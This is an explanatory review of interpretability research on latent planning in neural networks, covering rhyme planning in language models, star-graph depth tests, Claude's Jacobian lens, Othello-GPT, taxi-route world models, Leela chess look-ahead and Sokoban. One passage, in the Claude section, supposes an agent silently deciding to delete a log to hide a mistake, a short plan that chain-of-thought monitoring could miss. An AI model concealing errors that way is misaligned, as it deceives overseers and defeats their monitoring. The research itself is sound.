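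Gemma-2-2B improvised the ending "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for the carrot couplet used to test Haiku. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final word, where the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" both contributed to the choice.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. The researchers examined 60 short programming tasks solved by its instruction-tuned version, which has extra training in following requests. Their method found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. Some cases were ambiguous because suppressing a feature made the output nonsensical, which could mean that the researchers had removed a plan or had only damaged the network.

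In one task, the model had to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers:

$$T(n) = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

Features that promote "2" were active before the model wrote the formula's first bracket. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a recursive program instead of the formula, and the program failed the tests.

The result is striking, but the label "plan" may be too generous. The earliest of these features was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, and a network is unlikely to have worked out a formula that early. A feature gets the label if the later word is among the ten or so words it promotes most, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these features also promote unrelated words. The feature at "find" may therefore have mattered for a reason mostly unrelated to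 the "2" in the formula.

The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a mistaken "−", and it wrote a wrong formula. Suppressing the features for "−" made it write the right one. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines plans the model can already form. That is plausible, but they chose tasks that the tuned model had already solved, so its perfect score was guaranteed.

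### How the results fit together

The findings of all the studies could be true of a model that writes most of its second line without regard to the rhyme, then, with three words to go, uses the earlier word "brick" to choose an ending such as "withstanding every trick".

This model would pass the regeneration test, because "withstanding every" makes "trick" more likely than chance. Steering at the word "brick" would change the rhyme and the last few words, which is successful planning under the definition in *What's the plan?* because that definition sets no minimum distance. Hanna and Ameisen would find that the model represents the rhyme ahead of time but that most of the line does not prepare for it. Ma and Rui would find no effect at the line break, because the model reads the rhyme from "brick" when it needs it. If no feature for "trick" became active until the last moment, the model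 would count as an improviser under the 2025 definition.

The word "universal" is justified if it means that, in a wide range of open models, an expected rhyme influences at least some of the words before it. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that these models usually choose a word at the line break and build the whole line around it, as Haiku did with "rabbit". The mechanism Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 and the late-acting heads in Gemma2 9B suggest that most of the preparation happens near the end of the line.

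Some disagreement remains, and nobody has run the regeneration test and Hanna and Ameisen's test on the same Qwen3 couplets to see whether the choice of test explains it. Feature-based methods may also miss plans. *Planning or Improvisation?*, which repeats Haiku's line-break experiment with seven combinations of open model and transcoder, points out that a search for features that write a rhyme word can find a plan only if those features represent it. A model that stores "something ending in *-ick*" in another form could appear to have no plan.

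These experiments support no more of the four conditions than Haiku's couplet did. Larger models represent "accountant" before its article and a rhyme sound before the end of the line, and their output depends on those representations. But a learned association between "accountant" and "an" would be enough to produce the right article. In Gemma-2-2B, "2" and "−" compete for influence, but this doesn't show that the model predicts what would follow from each.

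### Growth with scale

Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were better at writing "an" when the noun required it, and their rhymes were easier to redirect. Hanna and Ameisen also found that forward planning develops before backward planning. *What's the plan?* reports that larger models scored higher on planning across several families, and that instruction-tuned models scored higher than untuned ones.

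Part of this growth may reflect better rhyming. All the rhyming scores in *What's the plan?* correlate with how often a model rhymes correctly, and researchers can measure little planning in a model that often misses the rhyme. Whether a model uses the line break is even less closely related to its size. Gemma2 9B uses it, but Llama-3.1-70B does not. Within Gemma-3, patching the line break had no effect at 12B and a large effect at 27B, a jump that a curve fitted to the smaller models would not have predicted.

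None of these groups tested a current frontier model. Frontier models differ from the open ones in training as well as size, and training may matter a great deal for planning. When a model is trained to predict human text, it is always given the correct earlier words. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is penalized slightly for that token but is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could strengthen that pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes, but they didn't test this.

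We therefore can't infer from the results up to 70B how far ahead a frontier model plans within its activations. Planning increased with size within model families, which is a reason to expect more of it in larger models, but the experiments don't show whether planning would extend from a few words to a whole line, or from words to the results of actions. The weak planning in Qwen-3 14B also doesn't show that much larger models, trained differently, plan equally little.

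## How many steps ahead a model can plan without writing anything down

Path-finding puzzles are better suited than couplets to measuring how many steps ahead a model can plan in its activations, because researchers can set the number of steps that the answer depends on. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to choose a rhyme, so couplets can't show how long the plan is. In the best path-finding test, the models found the first move of paths between three and seven steps long without writing down any working.

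### The argument from constant time

A language model does the same number of sequential steps for every token, whether the question is trivial or very hard. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues conclude in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is *semi-decidable*, meaning that a program can eventually confirm every theorem that follows but may run forever on one that doesn't. A model that answers easy and hard cases equally fast can't be running such a program.

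The argument does establish that no network with a fixed number of layers can solve path-finding problems of every length in a single forward pass. In principle, a network can cover more than one step per layer, because it processes many positions in parallel. It could join single steps into two-step stretches, then join those into four-step stretches, and so on. But the number of layers limits how many times it can do this, so some paths will always be too long.

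This doesn't rule out planning by the network. A chess program that always looks exactly three moves ahead is planning, even though it does a limited amount of work per move. The theorem example also sets too high a standard, since no system that has to answer by a deadline can settle every case.

The limit also applies to each token rather than to the whole reply, so a model can get round it by writing out its reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that chain-of-thought prompts change the original prompt, and step-by-step training data changes the original training. That objection was fair when people had to supply the steps for each kind of problem, but it matters less now that frontier models routinely write long chains of thought, as Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) point out in *The Depth Ceiling*.

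### A puzzle without local clues

To measure how many steps fit into a forward pass, Xu and colleagues used *star graphs*. These consist of numbered points, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Several branches of equal length run outwards from a central node. The model has to name the first node on the way from the centre to the end of one branch. Here is a small example with three branches of three steps each:

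```
7 – 2 – 9 – 4
7 – 5 – 1 – 8
7 – 3 – 6 – 10
```

The model gets the graph only as a shuffled list of edges, such as "1 8, 7 3, 9 4, 2 9, 6 10, 7 5, 5 1, 7 2, 3 6", with 7 as the start and 8 as the target. The correct first step is 5.

The model can't choose the right first move by looking only at the neighbours of the start node, 7, because nodes 2, 5 and 3 each have two edges and lead into equally long branches, and the numbers are random. It has to connect the target, 8, to 1, then 1 to 5, and recognise 5 as a neighbour of 7. If it gets only as far as 1, it still has to guess among three first moves. The researchers left out two-step branches because the answer would then be the target's only neighbour, and the model could copy it.

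The researchers count the three edges between 7 and 8 as three planning steps. However, a model that has only seen three-step branches could look up two connections and stop, so the depths they report may be one higher than the number of lookups it needs.

A model can beat chance on the puzzle only by using the connections between the first move and the target. Every test graph is new and randomly numbered, so the model can't have memorised which first move leads where.

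Guessing works more often when there are fewer branches, so the researchers converted accuracy into a *skill* score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of branches. A skill of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

A model has *latent planning capacity* at a given depth if its skill there is too high to be luck for at least one of five branch numbers (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10). The statistical threshold is strict, since guessing would pass it at most once in 100,000 attempts at a given branch number. However, the measure is generous in requiring a model to pass with only one branch number.

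### Three to seven steps

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each combination of depth and number of branches. They began at a depth of three steps and stopped at the first depth where a model failed with every number of branches. They trained the models on only the correct first node, not the full path. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, from scratch. It had eight layers and 1.6 million parameters.

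| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none, but three solved examples in each prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, could plan only two steps deeper than the small transformer. Larger models did much better on graphs with many branches. The small transformer failed on three-step graphs with ten branches, which Qwen2.5-7B solved perfectly. Graph size doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-4o failed on graphs with two six-step branches (13 nodes) but solved graphs with ten three-step branches (31 nodes).

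The results were more irregular than the table suggests. At five steps, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o succeeded with every number of branches except four. There is no obvious reason four branches should be harder than five or ten, so whether training produces a working method probably depends partly on luck.

OpenAI doesn't offer public fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It reached five steps without examples and seven with them, and failed at eight. The five-step figure may be slightly low, because on six-step graphs with ten branches the model's skill was 0.17, just below the 0.178 needed to rule out luck with only 100 test graphs. Xu and colleagues treat seven steps as a lower bound on what the model could learn, since fine-tuning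 worked at least as well as examples in the other models they tested.

### Working backwards from the target

A network can solve a star graph by following all branches outwards at once until one reaches the target, or by tracing the path back from the target. Tracing back requires less work, because the target is at the end of a branch and only one path leads away from it.

The small transformer seems to have learned to trace the path back from the target. The researchers measured what share of the last token's attention to the edges went to the correct path. On four-step graphs with four branches, which the network couldn't solve, the correct branch got a quarter, the same as if attention were spread evenly. On the three-step graphs that it solved and that had three or more branches, the correct path got clearly more than an even share. Early layers attended to the target and later ones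 to edges progressively closer to the start, which also fits tracing back.

With two branches, attention was split evenly between them whether or not the network succeeded. The network may have followed one branch and chosen the other if the target wasn't there. The researchers didn't intervene on the attention, so tracing back is a plausible but unproven explanation of the pattern.

Mistakes on deeper graphs also suggest that models traced the path back. When the researchers tested fine-tuned models on longer branches than those in training, many wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. For Qwen2.5-7B, these made up 95% of errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models found the right branch but could not complete every step. But Qwen2.5-7B may have learned a simpler rule, such as always naming the node two steps back from the target. That rule gives the right answer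 on the three-step graphs it was trained on and a node too far along on longer ones. It can't explain the larger models' results, because they also solved shallower graphs than they were trained on.

Star graphs meet more of the four conditions than couplets do. The prompt states the outcome, and the model has to work out which first move leads there. Its choice depends on that work, since it has no other way to beat chance. But the model can find the right move by tracing back from the target, without predicting where the other moves lead, so it doesn't have to compare alternatives. The prompt also supplies the graph, so success doesn't show that the model has its own knowledge of what actions do.

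### Finding a method and carrying it out

A shortage of layers can't fully explain the small transformer's limit. With 16 or 32 layers instead of eight, it still failed at four steps. More attention heads or longer lists of activations didn't help either.

During training, the network usually first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing. It then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. Partial progress doesn't improve the answer. In the example above, a network that has learned to get from 8 to 1 still has to guess between 2, 5 and 3, so training does little to reinforce that first step.

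Training can fail to find a method that a network is able to carry out. The clearest evidence is that models trained on five-step graphs also did better than chance on deeper ones, with the best reaching eight steps, while models trained directly on graphs with six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance.

This distinction also helps reconcile two earlier studies, which Xu and colleagues summarise. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that transformers failed completely on star graphs with ordinary training, but they didn't examine the shallow graphs on which success is possible. Their networks also learned a shortcut. When the training answer is the whole path, the network is given each correct node before it predicts the next, so it can get most of the path right by following one edge at a time, without learning to choose the first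 move.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a mix of shallow and deep problems. The networks then planned almost perfectly over at least 15 steps in a single forward pass. A longer path only requires more repetitions of the same lookup, so a network can learn the lookup on short paths and extend it to long ones. Training on a single depth removes this progression from short paths to long ones.

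Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the path back from the target before answering, such as "8 1 5" in the example. All the language models learned to solve graphs with 20-step branches within about 20 training updates. These models could write their steps and were also shown in training what those steps should be, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. In another experiment, the researchers gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training. It then solved six-step graphs with two branches without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached without this help. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps.

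Training on problems of a single depth is an unusually hard way to learn. Ordinary training text contains problems of many depths and may resemble the mixture that Saparov and colleagues used. But GPT-5.4 failed at eight steps even after its full training, so broad training evidently doesn't guarantee deep latent planning. The researchers tested only star graphs, so the models might plan further on familiar material than on random numbers.

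### How far ahead, and with how many options

Star graphs measure only how long a chain a model can follow. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looks at both a model's *planning horizon*, which is how far its computations reach into the coming text, and whether the model is *branch-aware*, meaning that it keeps several possible continuations available before it commits to one.

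To avoid the weaknesses of probes, they trained a separate network to compress groups of activations into short codes, then measured how much the codes from one part of the computation reveal about those from another. This quantity is called *mutual information*:

$$I(X; Y) = \sum_{x,\,y} p(x, y)\, \log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ might be the code for activations before the answer and $Y$ the code for activations at a later word. The sum runs over all pairs of code values, and $p$ is how often a value or pair occurs. Suppose each code is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If the two always match, their mutual information is one bit. If they are unrelated, every logarithm is zero, so their mutual information is zero.

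The researchers applied this to an artificial grammar, path-finding tasks and natural text. Activations before the output contained information about words beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next word when only local grammar mattered. Training a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once slightly extended how far ahead it looked. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that ordinary next-token training puts little pressure on models to plan.

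The activations also contained information about correct continuations that the model didn't write. This is relevant to the third condition because a model can't compare alternatives without representing them. But a prompt that contains two valid routes may leave information about both in the activations even if the model never compares them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information to compare settings within an experiment, not as a direct measure of planning. Their method measures averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show how the model computed any one answer.

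### Silent intermediate steps in Claude

Anthropic researchers have since read and altered some of the intermediate steps in Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), they introduce the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, the lens averages the effect of small changes in that layer on the final one:

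$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers many positions in a thousand texts. Combining this average with the step that turns final activations into token scores gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. The *J-space* is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

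One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

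The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would bypass the second step. The researchers checked this by swapping either the intermediate word or the answer at different layers. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests the model used that word before computing the answer.

When Opus 4.5 solved an arithmetic problem, each step used up some of its layers. It correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. On a scale where the network's layers run from 0 to 100, the lens's top word became 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Activation patching confirmed this order. A much longer calculation would not fit unless the model started earlier or used fewer layers per step.

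These examples involve facts and arithmetic, not actions. In the example closest to a decision, the researchers showed the model a list of its past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the latest result had made it happy or sad. They also told it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice. In the happy version, the lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model chose A. In the sad version, the lens showed words such as "switch", and the model chose B. Exchanging the directions for these words reversed both choices.

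The choice therefore depended on an internal strategy that the model never wrote down. However, repeating an action after a good result and switching after a bad one is a standard example of model-free behavior, and the experiment found no evidence that the model predicted the result of either choice. In a separate test that also swapped directions, the model changed its wording to suit a new planned rhyme. This shows no more foresight about consequences than the earlier rhyme experiments did.

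Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for the words the model was about to write. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text. Performance on school-level maths problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They take this to mean that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

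In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with their theory that information in the brain is conscious when many separate processes can use it. They argue that the J-space emerges in training because it helps with flexible planning. That may be right, but none of these experiments required the model to predict and compare the results of several actions. There is better evidence for their view that layers act as serial steps, which the sum illustrates well. They also point out that the brain can keep a thought active through recurrent loops, while information in a transformer passes through the layers only once per token. A model can partly make up for this by writing things down.

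Xu and colleagues see this dependence on writing as good for safety, since people could find long plans by reading a model's chain of thought. That is reasonable for plans that need many dependent steps, but harmful plans can be short. An agent might need only two or three steps to work out that deleting a log would hide a mistake, and even the small transformer reached that depth on star graphs.

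## World models and look-ahead in networks trained on games and routes

In a star graph, the prompt lists every connection, so the model doesn't need to know beforehand what leads where, but an agent in a game or a city usually does. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in networks trained on board games and taxi routes, where they know the true rules and can check the network against them. Some of these networks have a model of the world but don't use it to choose actions.

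The term "world model" is also confusing because researchers use it in different senses. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *World Models* that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often define it narrowly, as a learned *transition function* (the $P(s' \mid s, a)$ in the planning formula) and a reward predictor. Elsewhere in AI, it can mean any general-purpose simulator. In studies of board games, it often means only a representation of the current position.

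### A board inside a network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The model had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc.

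One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network, compared with about 25% on an untrained one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes did worse in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the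 opponent, so its representation of a black disc switches every turn. Linear probes trained to read "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" reached 99.6% accuracy.

Both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The two lists differed by an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have memorised responses to them. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, an average difference of 0.10 moves, by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer.

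The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without supervision and found that the models had learned similar board features.

Othello-GPT therefore represents the state of its world and uses that representation to produce legal moves. It also represents which discs the latest move flipped, so it computes the effects of moves that players have already made. But no experiment found it computing the board that a candidate move would produce. Doing so would not help the version trained on random games predict moves, because every legal move is an equally good prediction and the training does not reward winning. This makes it a very clear example of a model that represents its world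 without planning.

The network doesn't always need its internal representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler rules are enough once few squares remain empty. Editing the board representation still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

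### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a harder test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections, then turned taxi trips into sequences that gave the origin and destination, followed by directions such as "East" and "North". One set of sequences followed the shortest routes, a second followed the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths (to mimic varying traffic), and a third followed random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set.

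The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path between new pairs of origin and destination 97% of the time. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and a probe could usually read its current intersection from the activations, so by the standards of the first Othello study it had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified form of Connect Four to show why legal next steps are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but almost all its moves would be legal because columns are rarely full.

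Their alternative uses the *Myhill–Nerode theorem* from the theory of formal languages. If two situations are truly different, some sequence of steps is legal in one and illegal in the other, though that sequence may be long. A network with the right map should therefore pass two tests:

- *Compression*: if two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
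- *Distinction*: if two routes lead to different situations, the network should recognise the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that are valid in one situation of each pair but not the other. The test's *recall* is the share of these continuations that the network accepts in the correct situation and rejects in the other. The researchers count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step a probability above 1%.

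In the last test, the researchers forced the network to take detours. At random steps, they replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Location probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of detour per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
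| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional random errors in otherwise correct directions can't explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to true routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

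The low scores may partly reflect training on shortest routes rather than errors in the networks' maps of the streets. Such training favors giving a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability below 1%, and the test then counts that street as missing. This can't explain the detour results, since there the networks only had to give a legal route from wherever they ended up. Nor does it explain why the network trained on random routes failed half of the compression tests.

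The taxi driver from the rhyme example could handle a detour, having memorised the right turn at every junction for every destination. The networks trained on shortest routes handled detours worse than this driver would. They seem to have learned directions that work along familiar kinds of route, and to lose track of their position when forced off one. Handling detours well would not have shown planning either, since the driver can do it without predicting anything.

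Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well, and nearly all its moves were still legal after the researchers forced unusual moves. The version trained on about 112,000 championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it broke down immediately after forced moves. Random games cover situations that skilled players avoid, which probably explains the difference. The best-known Othello results come from models trained on random games, the more favourable kind of data.

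The researchers found a similar pattern in language models available at the time. GPT-4 solved every complete three-person seating puzzle but passed only 21% of the compression tests, in which two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible. Current models are far stronger, so that figure is mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between solving a task and tracking its states remains useful.

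### When competence requires a world model

A theorem from 2025 seems to point the other way. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals can consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, such as "reach this state, then that one". For every such goal, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An observer can then work out each transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

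$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate $\hat{P}$ improves as the agent becomes more reliable (smaller $\delta$) or handles longer goals (larger $n$). If an action works with probability 0.7 and a perfect agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, the maximum error rises to 0.092.

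The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot tries to step forward on ice ten times. Before it starts, it presses one of two buttons. The left button wins if at most $r$ steps succeed, and the right button wins if more than $r$ succeed. If each step succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A good agent therefore presses right when $r$ is six and left when $r$ is seven. An observer who sees the choice change between these values can infer that the probability is close to 0.7 without watching the robot walk. Longer series of steps give finer estimates, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

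The theorem is compatible with the taxi results, because giving good directions along ordinary routes is a narrow skill. The networks trained on shortest routes couldn't reach the same destinations after a few detours, so they fall well short of the generality the proof assumes. Richens and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't hold for agents that pursue only one-step goals.

The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. An observer does this by asking the agent a long series of questions and analyzing the answers statistically. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a world model when it acts. A table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, and an agent could follow it without predicting anything. Only examining the network's internals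 can show whether it computes with these probabilities, so the theorem doesn't establish the second or fourth condition for planning.

### Chess moves that the network has not yet played

The best evidence that a network uses predictions to choose actions comes from chess. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network takes a position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats each square as a token, so researchers can examine what information it stores on a particular square.

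Most chess moves need little foresight, so Jenner and colleagues chose positions where foresight should matter. They started from 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve. From the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network solved. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count these as three moves. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 before it plays the knight to g6.

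To test this with activation patching, they altered a single detail of each position, chosen to change Leela's preferred move but have little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much each patch lowered the correct move's *log odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of that move. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most important other square in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

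An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's, in this example from h4 to g6. Blocking that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Blocking all of the head's other 4,095 connections at once had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow how particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the matching heads from carrying information onwards from the third move's destination, Leela could not use information about what the piece would do there, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

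Finally, a probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Leela therefore holds this information and uses it, whereas most of the models in which Ma and Rui could read the rhyme at the line break did not use it.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025) studied this question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles suited to studying alternative lines. He reports that Leela considers more than one line, and that corrupting the squares important to one often makes it choose another. This is better evidence of comparison than the "rabbit" and "habit" features, because the choice seems to depend on how each line would continue. It still doesn't show how the network weighs the lines against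 each other.

Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square. It matters much less in other patterns, which suggests that the network has learned methods for particular situations more than a general search procedure.

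### Correct moves that the network finds and then drops

Look-ahead can work normally without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 positions in which the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which passes a middle layer's activations through the network's final step to show what move the network would choose if it stopped there.

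The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten" puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. The probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and the connection in layer 12 still supported the correct first move. In one puzzle, blocking that connection lowered the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network had looked ahead, which raised the probability of the right move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

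The likely cause is a bias toward safe moves. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering added 519 solutions and lost 129, so the bias sometimes leads to the right move.

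Leela has a second output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the player's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that compared these estimates for the two moves would therefore nearly always have picked the correct one.

This matters for the fourth condition because finding a planning mechanism in a network doesn't show that the network will act on its plan. In Leela, look-ahead and habits both causally affect the move, and either can determine it. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where a correct answer appears in the middle layers but later layers replace it, such as when the prompt contains false examples.

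### Plans that improve with thinking time

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush and colleagues, examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The network is *recurrent*, which means it feeds its activations back into its own layers. It runs through those layers several times before each move and carries the activations over to the next move.

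Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, these readings form a route for the player and for each box. The network developed these routes over its internal steps and often replaced bad ones. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the player tended to follow it, even if it was longer than the natural one.

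When the researchers made the player stand still at the start of a level, the network used the extra time to keep revising its plan, and it solved more levels. During training, this benefit appeared at around the same time as the plans that the probes could read. A fixed mapping from board positions to moves would gain nothing from waiting, because the board stays the same. In an earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network of this kind sometimes walks in circles in difficult positions, which gives it extra time to compute.

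Taufeeque and colleagues later described part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain groups of activations each represent a push in one direction, with one value per square. The weights between these groups encode how a push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a transition function. The network uses these weights to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

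This is the most complete example of learned planning so far. The network represents a route before taking it, predicts where pushes will move the boxes, drops routes that fail and acts on the one that remains. Its method of comparison may be crude, since it blocks bad routes instead of calculating a value for every option. But its choice depends on where its actions would lead, and researchers can trace part of the calculation in the weights.

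### How far the game results carry over

These networks had unusually strong reasons to learn to plan. The Sokoban network earned rewards only by getting results in a single small world with fixed rules. Leela's network learned by a less direct route, from games in which a search program chose the moves. For each position, its training target was the share of the search spent on each move:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}$$

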